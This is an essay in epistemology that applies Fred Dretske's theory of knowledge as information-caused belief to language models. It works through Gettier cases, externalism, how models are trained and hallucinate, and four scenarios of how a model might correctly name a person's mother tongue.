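# Information-caused belief as an account of what AI systems know

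## What it takes to know, and where a language model's answers come from

Information-caused belief is an idea from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that to know that something is so is to have a belief caused or sustained by the information that it is so. People now also apply the idea to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer many factual questions correctly. People readily say that such a model "knows" the capital of Germany. Whether they should depends partly on what knowledge is and partly on how the model's answer is connected to the fact.

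Computer scientists have tended to use the word "know" loosely. According to *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), many papers follow a 2019 test by Fabio Petroni and co-workers, on which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and a paraphrase of it with "Hamburg". Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two professions favour different definitions. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosopher argues that models can have "tacit knowledge", Martin Davies's notion about how a system's inner structure explains its behaviour. That leaves open whether a model ever knows a plain fact in the way a person does.

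### Why true belief is not enough

Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is so, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. It is different from knowing Alyssa personally. Philosophers write p for what the person knows, and most agree that knowing p requires p to be true and the person to believe it.

Truth and belief are not enough for knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right. He was guessing and did not know that it would land tails. The word "know" may also have a looser sense in which true belief is enough. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to count those who answer "Vienna". Petroni's test works in much the same way. If people meant only this when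 they said that a model knows things, marking its answers would settle whether it does. The dispute is about the stronger sense, in which William did not know.

The traditional remedy adds a third requirement, justification, which means that the believer must have good reasons. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that this still falls short. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without realising it. So his conclusion is true, he believes it, and his reasons are good. Yet hardly anyone would say that he knows it, because he based his belief on Jones's coins and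 it is true because of his own.

The argument assumes that a person can have good reasons for believing something false, and that good reasons carry over to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. One could reject the first assumption and accept only reasons that guarantee the truth. But evidence about the outside world almost never does, so people would know next to nothing about it. Most epistemologists therefore accept weaker reasons, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. Some philosophers instead tried forbidding any false step in the reasoning, but others soon found beliefs that were true by luck and involved no false step.

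### Knowledge from outside the knower's view

If Smith has good reasons for his belief and still does not know, he may lack something he could never find by examining those reasons. Externalism holds that what makes a true belief knowledge may lie outside the knower's awareness. The philosopher David Armstrong introduced the word in 1973 for accounts on which knowledge depends on "some natural relation" between the believer's state and the situation that makes the belief true. Hilary Kornblith tells this history in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Hilary Kornblith* reprints. Alvin Goldman's causal theory of 1967 was an early account of this type. It holds that a person knows it is raining when the rain caused the belief that it is raining. Smith fails this test because the coins in his own pocket did not help cause his belief.

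Internalists disagree. They hold that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer can find by reflection, or at least one of the believer's own mental states. They object that if someone is sure a company's shares will fall tomorrow but can offer no reason, it seems odd to call the belief rational merely because some hidden process behind it happens to be a good one. Externalists answer that many ordinary beliefs are similar. People who see a cube on a table believe it is there, but struggle to say what their reason is. Armstrong also replied, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*, that a correct definition of an albino may not help anyone spot one. Likewise, what makes a belief knowledge need not be something anyone can use to check whether they know.

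This does not refute the internalist, who may say that checking was the point all along. But it does explain why externalism suits the question about machines. As Oliveira, in *Externalism About Knowledge*, describes the view, reflective assurance can sometimes supply the connection between belief and fact, and the connection can also exist without it. Small children, who cannot defend their beliefs, can then have knowledge. Armstrong used a thermometer as his model of the connection, and UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* add that people often feel tempted to credit computers with knowledge of this kind too. Nobody has to decide whether a language model can reflect on its grounds before asking whether its answers hang on the facts in the right way. (Whether a model has beliefs is a dispute of its own; "belief" can stand for the time being for whatever state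 of the model yields its answer.)

Externalists disagree about what the right way is. Some require a causal link between fact and belief, some require a process that mostly yields truths, and some look at what the believer would have believed had things been different. These tests often give the same result for people, but they can more easily give different results for a system that acquires its answers as a language model does.

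### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has about 600 billion weights. When a user types a question, the network turns the text into numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and produces a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The system picks a likely piece, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The network computes new internal numbers, called activations, during each run, but its weights don't change after training.

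The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. Wherever the network gives too little probability to the next piece of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable next time. If a few of the texts mention that a certain composer grew up speaking Finnish, each of them changes the weights a little. Afterwards the model has no access to the texts. Only their combined effect on the weights remains, mixed with the effects of everything else in training, and nobody can find a sentence about the composer by inspecting the network.

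According to their system card, Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, models from September 2026, on a mixture of public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. A fact can therefore pass through many steps before it affects a model's weights. For example, a person tells an interviewer something, a journalist writes it up, an encyclopedia editor copies it, a model paraphrases the encyclopedia, and the paraphrase ends up in the training text of the next model.

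Pre-training fits the network to what people have written, whether or not it is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained on flawless text would still make mistakes, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also derive a rough lower bound on such errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pre-training alone.

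A person's name is a good guide to their mother tongue, though not to their birthday. A network trained on text where thousands of Finnish names appear next to the word "Finnish" can therefore correctly identify the mother tongue of people who appear nowhere in that text.

The second stage, post-training, makes the model more likely to answer in such a case. Developers have the model respond to many prompts and adjust the weights towards responses that score well, either because human judges prefer them or, in fields like mathematics and programming, because a check shows them to be correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". A model that guesses the language from the name and is right 95 times in 100 averages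 0.95 points a question, while a model that always answers "I don't know" averages zero. Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.1. Since only the answer counts, "Finnish" scores the same whether it came from a biography or from the ending of a surname. This incentive to guess matters most when the model has the least information to draw on. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that the rarer a subject is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it.

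Information can also reach a model through its prompt, the text that the network processes when it answers. The prompt can contain more than the user's question. Many finished products search the web and add what they find, and users paste in their own documents. This added text doesn't change the network's weights. It affects the answer through the activations, and only on that occasion.

### Four answers to the same question

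Researchers recognized early on that a correct answer can come from a name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes an imaginary quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, then gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. After the second answer, one doubts that the contestant knew the first. BERT, a language model of that period, gave these same two answers. When Poerner and colleagues removed the questions whose answers were too easy to guess from the name, the score of BERT's smaller version fell from 29.2 to 20.2 per cent correct.

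Models have improved greatly since then, but a higher score does not remove the ambiguity about how an answer arises. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, which other researchers had treated as recall of facts. They judged that 510 probably rested on shortcuts such as the sound of a name, and that in 365 the subject was too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists facts, in over a dozen languages, that were absent from the training data yet predictable, and many of them concern somebody's native language. Real answers presumably often mix recall and shortcuts. Saynova and colleagues aimed to collect clear examples of each and did not try to classify every answer.

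A theory of knowledge also needs clear examples to work on. Suppose a user asks a model what the mother tongue of a person with a Finnish-sounding name is, and the model correctly answers "Finnish". The model could have arrived at this answer in any of four ways.

In case A, the model recalls the answer. Its training text included accurate accounts of this person's life, which shaped its weights. The answer depends on those accounts. If they had contained "Swedish" instead, the model would have answered "Swedish".

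In Case B, the model has no information about this person except the name, either in its weights or in the prompt. It answers using a name rule that is right for 95 in 100 people with names like this one. The other five grew up speaking another language, and the model would answer "Finnish" for them too.

In case C, the lucky fiction, the training text contained a single account of this person, which its writer had made up, including the person's mother tongue. By chance, the writer got the mother tongue right. The model's answer depends on that account just as the answer in case A depends on the accurate ones.

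In Case D, the double cause, the prompt contains an accurate document about the person that lists their mother tongue as Finnish. But without the document, the name alone would have led the model to the same answer.

Each case has a human counterpart. B matches the quiz contestant. C resembles the case of a liar who means to mislead someone but tells them the truth by mistake. D resembles a sequel to Gettier's stories that *Epistemic Luck* retells. Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. His evidence about the Ford is misleading, but he is also sitting in a Barcelona café with Brown. Most people feel that Smith knows, since his good ground would have been enough without the bad one. It is less obvious how far this judgment carries over to D, because Smith draws on both of his grounds, whereas the description of D leaves open how much the document contributes.

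A test that marks answers would give the model full credit for all four. Inspecting the network would not separate all four either, because the weights could be identical in A and C, which differ in what a writer did before training began. Which of the four answers is knowledge, and why?

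## Dretske's account: knowledge as belief caused by information

On Dretske's theory, whether each of the four answers is knowledge depends on what caused it. He set out the theory in his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, and condensed it to a few pages in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983). He defined knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains, and the definition does not mention reasons or evidence. Someone who looks at a half-full bottle of wine in good light knows that there is wine left, and Dretske saw no need for them to have an argument for it. He also wanted to leave open the possibility that a frog, a rat or his dog could know things.

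### What a signal carries

In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske uses "information" only for what is true, although people often use the word for anything stored or written down. A computer can store "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" in the same way, but Dretske does not call the second sentence information, because nobody could learn the capital of Italy from it. His notion is closer to the way tree rings indicate a tree's age. Twenty rings indicate that a tree is twenty years old only if it is that old, and they do so even if nobody counts them.

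In the formal definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is whatever the signal is about, F is some property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Before the signal, there was some chance that s was not F, and given the signal, there is none. For example, a car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

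The definition includes k because what a person learns from a signal depends on what that person already knows. Suppose two people learn that a chess player's knight is not on a certain square. One of them already knows that it could be on only one other square, so that person learns where the knight is. Including k puts the word "knows" inside a definition meant to explain knowledge, which looks circular. Dretske answers that one can apply the definition again to each thing in k, and so on back.

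The connection between signal and fact must also be more than a coincidence. If two rooms both happen to be at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries no information about the temperature in the other, because it would have read 72 whatever the temperature in the other room.

To work out how much information gets from one place to another, Dretske borrowed from the mathematical theory of communication, which the American engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Dretske's example is an office where eight employees must choose one of themselves for an unpleasant task. They draw lots, the lot falls on Herman, and they send their employer a memo with his name on it. When n outcomes are equally likely, the one that occurs generates log₂ n bits of information, so the choice of Herman generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The amount that reaches the employer is

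information transmitted = information generated − equivocation.

Equivocation is the uncertainty about the source that remains after the signal arrives. For each memo the employer might receive, we find the probability p that each employee was chosen by lot, given that memo, and add up −p log₂ p over all the employees. Equivocation is the average of these sums, weighted by the probability of each memo.

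If the employees and their messenger are honest, a memo that names Herman gives Herman a probability of 1 and everyone else 0, and the same is true of every other name. So the equivocation is zero, and the memo carries all 3 bits.

Suppose the messenger loses the memo on the way, writes a new one with one of the eight names picked at random, and happens to pick "Herman". The employer reads the same true sentence as before. But all eight employees are still equally likely to have been chosen, so the equivocation is 3 bits and the memo carries no information about who was chosen.

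Suppose, finally, that Barbara is in poor health, and her colleagues have agreed to write "Herman" if she is chosen. A memo naming Herman then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because Herman and Barbara are equally likely to have been chosen. The memo names Herman two times in eight, and the other memos leave no uncertainty, so the equivocation is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits. The channel therefore carries 2.75 of the 3 bits. An employer who reads "Herman" does not learn that Herman was chosen, because it may have been Barbara.

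The figure of 2.75 is an average over all the memos, but the definition of information applies to one signal at a time. Even in Barbara's office, a memo that names Nancy leaves no doubt that Nancy was chosen. In 1981 Dretske held that such a memo carries that information. He later treated this as a choice on which philosophers differ, and illustrated it with a meter that is accurate over only part of its range.

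Dretske requires a probability of 1 because a lower threshold, such as 0.9, would let information get lost. A signal could carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and that it is heavy (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is red and heavy, since the probability of both could be about 0.83. Copying would cause a similar problem. If a copy makes it 0.91 probable that the original was a certain way, and a copy of that copy makes it 0.91 probable that the first copy was, the second copy may make it less than 0.9 probable that the original was. The information would then be lost even though each copy carried the information about the one before it. Dretske calls the rule that perfect copies lose no information the "xerox principle".

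The philosopher Patrick Suppes was not persuaded by these two arguments. In *Probability and information*, he replied that people expect a conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises to be less certain than each premise, and that they expect copies to degrade. That seems fair about the everyday word "information", but Dretske's third argument concerns knowledge directly. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Before looking, they do not know that it is red. If a probability of 94 per cent is too low for knowledge, 95 or 99 per cent hardly seems better, and any threshold below 100 per cent would be arbitrary.

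### How information can cause a belief

Dretske uses an example to explain how something as abstract as information can cause a belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three more times. The pattern carries the information that your friend has arrived. If you hear the pattern and it makes you believe that your friend is there, then the information caused your belief, and you know that your friend has arrived. But if any knock would have made you believe this, you don't know it (assuming that someone else could have been at the door), even though your friend did knock in the right pattern. The knocks may also frighten a fly and rattle the windows, but the information did not cause those effects, because any other knocks of the same loudness would have had them too.

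On Dretske's account, information causes a belief when the physical feature of the signal that carries the information causes the belief. A signal can therefore carry the information that p and cause a true belief that p without the believer knowing that p, if a different feature caused the belief. For example, a language model's prompt might contain both a surname that suggests the answer and a sentence that settles it. If only the surname causes the model's belief, the model doesn't know the answer, even if the belief is true.

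Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, describes a gap that Alvin Plantinga found in this account. A signal might set off a neurological instrument that stimulates a person's brain so that they form the matching belief. Information has caused a true belief, but in the wrong way. Jäger therefore requires that the causal chain not be "deviant", but concedes that philosophers have found it difficult to say what that means. Other causal theories of knowledge have the same difficulty.

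The phrase "keeps in place" covers people who already believe something when they receive the information. Suppose someone believes a rumour that their neighbour has moved out, and then sees the empty house. Seeing the house did not cause the belief, because they already held it, but Dretske says the belief becomes knowledge if the information causally sustains it from then on.

It is hard to say what it means for information to sustain a belief. Lipson and Savitt (1987), in *A Dilemma For Causal Reliabilist Theories of Knowledge*, describe "teflon" beliefs, which a person holds for peculiar reasons and which information about their subject hardly ever changes. If the person receives the information that such a belief is true, he goes on believing it, as he would have anyway, and he does not seem to know it. They argue that Dretske cannot name any difference that the information makes in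 a genuine case of sustaining but not in this one. Asking whether the belief would have survived without the peculiar reasons may not separate the cases, because the information might then have produced the belief by itself, and the teflon believer would pass the test too. The objection seems good to me, at least where nobody can look inside the believer to see what the belief rests on.

On Dretske's account, a belief can be knowledge because of what caused it, even if the person's beliefs are not reliable in general. A gullible man would believe you if you told him that there were three elephants in your back garden. But if he looks over the fence and sees three elephants, Dretske holds that he knows they are there, "whatever else may be capable of causing" the belief.

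The example also shows that a person can know something without being a useful source. If the gullible man tells a third person about the elephants, that person learns nothing from him, since he might have said the same thing after hearing a joke. Similarly, a language model's answer might count as knowledge on Dretske's account even though a user who reads it doesn't get the information.

### Coins, tickets and twins

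Gettier's story of Smith and the ten coins causes no difficulty for this theory. The company president's assurance gave Smith a good reason to believe that Jones would get the job, but it could not carry that information, because Jones did not get the job and a signal cannot carry the information that something false is so. Nothing else Smith had seen made it certain that the successful candidate had ten coins in his pocket, so the theory does not count his belief that the candidate did as knowledge.

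The same reasoning covers lucky beliefs that do not come from an argument. In an example from The Informational Turn's *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases*, someone sees a big hairy dog, takes it for a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. But seeing a dog that looks like a sheep does not make it certain that the field contains a sheep, so the belief is not knowledge. These results depend on requiring a probability of 1. If 0.99 were enough, a signal could sometimes carry "information" that was false, and one could construct Gettier cases again.

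Lotteries show how strict the demand is. A million people each hold one ticket in a fair lottery with a single winner. Before the draw, each has an excellent reason to believe their own ticket will lose, and 999,999 of them are right. Yet Dretske thinks it is clear that none of them knows it. On his theory, they don't know because some equivocation remains for every ticket. Selling more tickets reduces the equivocation but never removes it.

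Dretske is equally strict about twins. Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door and believe that it is Jimmy, but he has a twin brother, Johnny, who looks just like him. If it could have been Johnny, you do not know that it is Jimmy, even though Johnny rarely comes home this early.

### What one may treat as fixed

If a signal must rule out Johnny, however rarely he comes home early, then perhaps it must also rule out a stranger disguised as Jimmy, or a hallucination of Jimmy. No signal could rule out all of these, so nobody would know anything. Dretske's answer starts from how engineers treat instruments. A voltmeter's pointer carries information about the voltage, even though the spring behind it could weaken, the resistance of the leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. An engineer who counted all of this as uncertainty about the voltage would have to say that nobody ever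 learns anything from an instrument. Engineers instead hold these things fixed and ask how the pointer varies with the voltage. Dretske calls the fixed circumstances "channel conditions".

These conditions must actually hold, though nobody has to check that they do. Some new batteries are defective, but if the one in a measuring instrument is sound, the instrument still delivers information, and Dretske would ignore the chance that the battery was defective. Similarly, a shopper who sees bananas knows that they are bananas even if there was a small chance that somebody had drugged the morning coffee, so long as nobody had.

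Dretske compares knowledge with emptiness. A refrigerator with no food in it is empty, although it is full of air, because air is not one of the things that count. Similarly, knowing something requires ruling out every possibility that counts, and epistemologists call these possibilities the relevant alternatives.

We may ignore one bad battery in a thousand, but not one winning ticket in a million. Part of the reason seems to be that the battery belongs to the channel that carries the information, while whether the ticket wins is the fact we want to know. This would explain why a ticket-holder can learn from a newspaper that her ticket has lost, even though newspapers may well misprint more than one number in a million. Unlike the odds, what the newspaper prints depends on the result of the draw.

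But the distinction does not cover every case. Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, says that someone who sees cookies in a jar can ordinarily ignore the possibility that they are papier-mâché fakes, even though whether they are cookies is the fact in question. And Johnny would presumably stop mattering if he emigrated. Dretske admits that the choice of what to hold fixed has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element", and says that our ordinary concept of knowledge does too. I think he is right about the ordinary concept, but this means that the probability of 1 in his definition, though it looks exact, depends on a prior judgment about which possibilities to ignore.

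Suppes thought that real measurement could not meet the condition at all. Every Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there is no particle. Scientists have known since the eighteenth century that some measurement errors have no cause that anyone can find and remove. Dretske had written that an attendant who looks at a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure, and Suppes objected that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads. Dretske's allowance for "certain tolerances" in instruments partly answers this objection, because the attendant may still know that the pressure lies within a certain range. It does not help with the Geiger counter, whose false clicks are part of its normal operation, so their absence cannot be treated as a fixed condition. Dretske should probably accept that a single click from such an instrument does not give knowledge of a particle.

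It is also unclear what "probability" means here. Dretske mentions an argument by Barry Loewer that no existing theory of probability meets the account's needs. If probability is long-run frequency, a probability of 1 still allows rare exceptions, so a signal could carry a falsehood. If it is somebody's degree of confidence, whether a person knows will depend on who is judging. Dretske replied that his approach is compatible with several interpretations, and that he preferred an objective one, such as frequency or a physical tendency. This does not really answer Loewer, because a theory can be compatible with several interpretations and still not get what it needs from any of them. It may be better to rely on Dretske's claim that the thermometer, given its location, would not read 72°F unless the room were at 72°F. This condition is clear enough to apply to cases, even if no theory of probability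 supports it.

### Zebras and painted mules

The best-known objection to the theory concerns a separate doctrine of Dretske's, his rejection of closure. Closure is the principle that if people know one thing, and know that a second thing follows from it, they also know the second. A visitor to a zoo sees a zebra and knows that it is a zebra. The visitor also knows that a zebra cannot be a mule painted with stripes. By closure, the visitor knows that the animal is not a painted mule. Dretske says the visitor does not know this, since a painted mule would look just the same. He recognises that most philosophers find rejecting closure preposterous, but he argues that if nobody could know about the zebra without first excluding every clever deception, nobody could know anything by looking.

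Jäger argued that Dretske cannot say this, given his definition of information. If the sight of the animal raises the probability that it is a zebra to 1, the probability that it isn't a painted mule must also become 1, since no zebra is a painted mule. If that probability was below 1 beforehand, the sight of the animal carries the information that it isn't a painted mule. And if the visitor infers this from the fact that it is a zebra, the sight of the animal is one of the causes of the conclusion. So the visitor knows that it isn't a painted mule, and by the same steps can know that there is a material world. Dretske thought that no one could learn such a thing from a signal. According to Jäger, Dretske agreed with these arguments and hoped to repair the theory.

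The argument assumes that the probability was below 1 before the signal arrived. Baumann (2006), in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, denies this. The background k consists of ordinary facts about the world, which already entail that there is a material world. Given k, the probability that there is one is therefore 1 from the start, so the signal cannot raise it and carries no information about it. Something can be certain in Dretske's objective sense even if we cannot find it out, so our inability to know that the sceptic is wrong does not imply, as Jäger had reasoned, that there is some probability that the sceptic is right. Baumann holds that the same reply works for the zebra case.

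This makes Dretske's two doctrines consistent, but it explains the failure of closure by a technicality about k and would not reassure anyone who found that failure absurd. Shackel (2006), in *Shutting Dretske's door*, also found flaws in Jäger's argument, but concluded that Dretske is committed to closure in some of the cases where he wanted to deny it. Mattingly (2023), in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis*, argues that the theory respects closure and instead violates the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. On this reading, if the sceptic is wrong, people can know a great deal about the world without being able to know that the sceptic is wrong.

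Who is right matters little for language models. On both Baumann's and Mattingly's readings, someone can get information about a zebra from a signal without also getting the information that the channel is working properly. A model could therefore know a person's native language without having evidence that its source was genuine.

### Do reasons have to come back in?

Dretske wanted to explain knowledge without appealing to justification, and several critics have thought that he could not. The Informational Turn retells a story by J. Christopher Maloney. Bob lives before scientists have discovered that water is H₂O, but he reads the idea in a science-fiction book and believes it. When a drop of rain falls on his hand, he concludes that it is H₂O. Whatever carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it is H₂O, since nothing can be one without being the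 other. So the drop carried that information and helped to cause Bob's belief. But he surely doesn't know that the drop is H₂O, because he got the idea that water is H₂O from science fiction.

One reply is that the raindrop was only part of the cause. Bob also relied on the book, which gave him no information about water. That suggests an extra condition, that every belief a person uses along the way must itself be caused by information. Bob fails this condition, and it does not mention reasons. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990), an article on Dretske's book, argues that there seems to be no way to tighten the theory without bringing back some version of justification. The extra condition looks like such a way, but it works badly in Bob's own case. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, and a fact that could not have been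 otherwise generates no information in Shannon's sense. Dretske's theory then does not distinguish a good way of learning that water is H₂O from a bad one. The extra condition helps only when the intermediate belief is about something that could have been different, such as a person's mother tongue.

Dretske had restricted his theory from the start to facts that could have been different. He had also restricted it to perceptual knowledge, in which someone sees of a thing in front of them that it is blue, or a dog, or their grandmother. Taken strictly, this would exclude language models, which have never perceived the people they answer questions about. But Lipson and Savitt point out that Dretske's own examples go further. In one of them, someone learns from a newspaper that a person has died. In another, someone knows that a peanut is under one shell because they can see that it isn't under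 the others. Dretske later described the restriction more generally, as one to empirical facts, and let a person know that Judy left a party early because someone who saw her leave told them. So information can reach a knower in words, provided that the words depend on the fact. (Whether the receiver also believes it is a separate matter, since a thermometer carries information too.)

### The four answers on this account

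In case A, the model recalls "Finnish" from accurate accounts of the person's life. This is knowledge if the accounts carried the information, and they did if their writers would not have written "Finnish" about someone who grew up speaking another language. The fact may have passed through an interview, an article and an encyclopedia on the way, but by the xerox principle, the last copy carries the same information as the first, as long as no step introduced any equivocation. However, an account can be accurate without carrying the information. If biographers often guess people's mother tongues from their surnames, a correct biography is correct only by luck, and faithful copies of it do not carry the information either.

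Case B is not knowledge. The name rule is right for 95 people in 100, which is hardly better than the bag with 94 red balls. If the other five all grew up speaking the same language, the name leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and it leaves more if they spoke several. These exceptions are real people with similar names, and treating it as a fixed background condition that this person is not one of them would assume the answer to the question.

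Case C, the lucky fiction, is like the office memo with a random name on it. The writer hit on the right mother tongue by chance, as the messenger hit on the right name. Even if the model copied the account perfectly, the account did not carry the information that the person grew up speaking Finnish, so the model could not get that information from it. On Dretske's theory, the model in case A knows the person's mother tongue and the model in case C does not, even if the two models have identical weights and give the same answer with the same confidence. An internalist will object to that, but Dretske would not, since the employer who reads "Herman" cannot tell an honest memo from a random one either.

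In case D, the double cause, the model has an accurate document as well as the name, and whether it knows depends on which of them produced its answer. If the model took "Finnish" from the document, the information in the document caused the answer, and the model knows. It knows even if the name could have produced the answer by itself, just as the gullible man can still know what he sees over the fence despite his weakness for stories. If the surname produced the answer and the document had no effect, the model is in the same position as in case B. If both contributed, Dretske's definition does not settle how large the document's share has to be. This is Lipson and Savitt's difficulty about sustaining, but because the believer here is a network, researchers can change the document or the network's activations and see whether the answer changes.

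## The case that models' correct answers are caused by information

In case A, a model recalls a person's mother tongue from accurate accounts of her life. On Dretske's theory, this is knowledge only if information travelled from her childhood to the model's answer. Some people think this could never happen, because a language model has only processed text.

### Contact with the world through text

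Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss this objection using cats as an example. On some theories, a mental state represents cats only if cats cause it in the right way, and no cat has affected a text-only model the way a cat affects someone who sees it. They reply that cats affect the model indirectly, because cats cause people to write about cats, and training on this writing gives the model its internal states about cats.

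They add that one thing can indicate another without either causing the other. In an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, a falling barometer indicates a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

However, this reply also covers answers that are not knowledge. In case B, the model guesses "Finnish" from a surname. The person's family presumably gave her both the surname and the language, so the name is connected to the fact much as the barometer is to the storm. Despite this causal connection, Dretske's theory does not count the guess as knowledge, because the rule linking surnames to languages has exceptions.

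Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, consider the objection that a model never encounters new facts, only more text. They answer that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. If you tell a model that Josh has a bag of 1,000 marbles and that 999 of them are red, you connect it to facts about Josh's marbles. The model's connection to the marbles goes through text, much as a person's goes through their eyes. The objector may say that people can check what they see by touching it, while a model can only collect more testimony. Cappelen and Dever think more testimony is enough, because a second report can settle a doubt about the first, but whether it does depends on where the second report came from.

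*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a similar point about words. It argues that people who have never been to Paris can still refer to it because they learned the name from others, and that a model's training text already has this connection to the city. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence in the training text as a random sample whose probability depends on everything the members of a society have sensed and done. This is a reason to expect text to contain traces of the world. But a sentence written by someone who misheard is also such a sample, so the dependence is weaker than Dretske requires.

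The same gap affects Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence that models carry information. They cite a model that researchers had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe, a small classifier trained to read facts off a network's activations, could tell what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That may be good enough to show that the model represents the board, since some theories of representation only ask for a raised probability. Dretske's theory of knowledge asks for a probability of 1. (Some of the errors may have been the probe's and not the model's.)

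### From the fact to the answer

Suppose the person in case A is a composer. A schoolfriend who often heard her speak Finnish at home writes a short account of her life, other websites copy it, and a developer trains a model on the copies. By the xerox principle, the model's answer carries the information that she speaks Finnish if no step introduces any equivocation. If one step loses that information, no later step in the same chain can restore it.

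First, the schoolfriend's belief must depend on the fact. Knowing it isn't always enough, as Graham (2000) shows in *Transferring Knowledge*. In his example, George can always tell a Médoc from a Chianti by taste, but he wrongly thinks that both come from Bordeaux. He drinks a Médoc, knows that it is a Bordeaux, and tells Michael so. But he would have told Michael the same after a Chianti, so Michael does not learn that the wine was a Bordeaux. Similarly, if the schoolfriend thinks Estonian is a kind of Finnish and the composer might have been Estonian, her readers can't learn from the word "Finnish" which of the two languages it was.

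Next, she must write what she believes, and the copies must contain "Finnish" only because her account did. An editor who guesses missing details from surnames breaks the chain, even if the guess is right. So does a model that adds details that aren't in her account when paraphrasing it for new training text.

The next step, from the text to the training update, is probably the safest, because "Swedish" would have moved the weights in a different direction from "Finnish". The difference is less certain to last, because all the later text changes the weights too and may erase the effect of one rare mention. The effect must also remain tied to this composer. If the network has confused her with someone of the same name, its answer may depend on the other person's childhood.

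When a user asks about the composer, the question must produce activations that depend on what the accounts contained, and those activations must make "Finnish" the likely answer. If the model answers "Finnish" only because of the surname, it is in the position of case B, even though its weights hold the information.

In the last step, many systems choose a word at random, weighted by probability. Suppose the model would still have given "Finnish" a 5 per cent chance if the accounts had contained "Swedish". Then the answer "Finnish" leaves some doubt about what the accounts contained, however well the network stored them. A developer can remove this doubt by having the system always choose the most probable word, provided this word would have changed with the accounts.

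### Learning from other people's words

People learn much of what they know through chains like this. Nobody alive heard Bach speak German, but many people know that he did. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony, and they count written reports as testimony too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, testimony depends on other sources such as perception and memory, but those sources do not depend on testimony. So a chain of reports has to start with someone who found out in another way. When one model trains on text that another model wrote, that person has to be earlier in the chain.

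Dretske designed his theory for perception, and Graham extends it to testimony. Graham argues that when a hearer accepts a report, the hearer's own state of understanding that the speaker has asserted something must carry the information. It is not enough for the report itself to carry it. Unlike Dretske, Graham also leaves room for a requirement that the hearer be justified.

Graham argues for this with a story about a planned coup. The military bribes or threatens a country's reporters into writing that the president has been assassinated, whatever happens. Only one reporter, Andy, refuses. The assassination takes place, and Andy sees it and reports it truthfully. Jenny reads his article, but she would have believed any of the other papers just as readily. Graham thinks she clearly doesn't know that the president is dead, even though Andy does.

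Jenny is like the person in Dretske's example who would have been convinced by any knock at the door. She reacts to a printed statement that the president is dead, and in her country that statement appears whether or not it is true.

Training resembles Jenny's reading in this respect, because the algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the words without checking who wrote them. If invented biographies of the composer were circulating alongside the schoolfriend's account, and the network would have learned from them just as easily, an answer that came from the true account might still not be knowledge. Case A therefore counts as knowledge only if the accounts are accurate and there is no serious possibility that the model would have taken the same answer from a false one.

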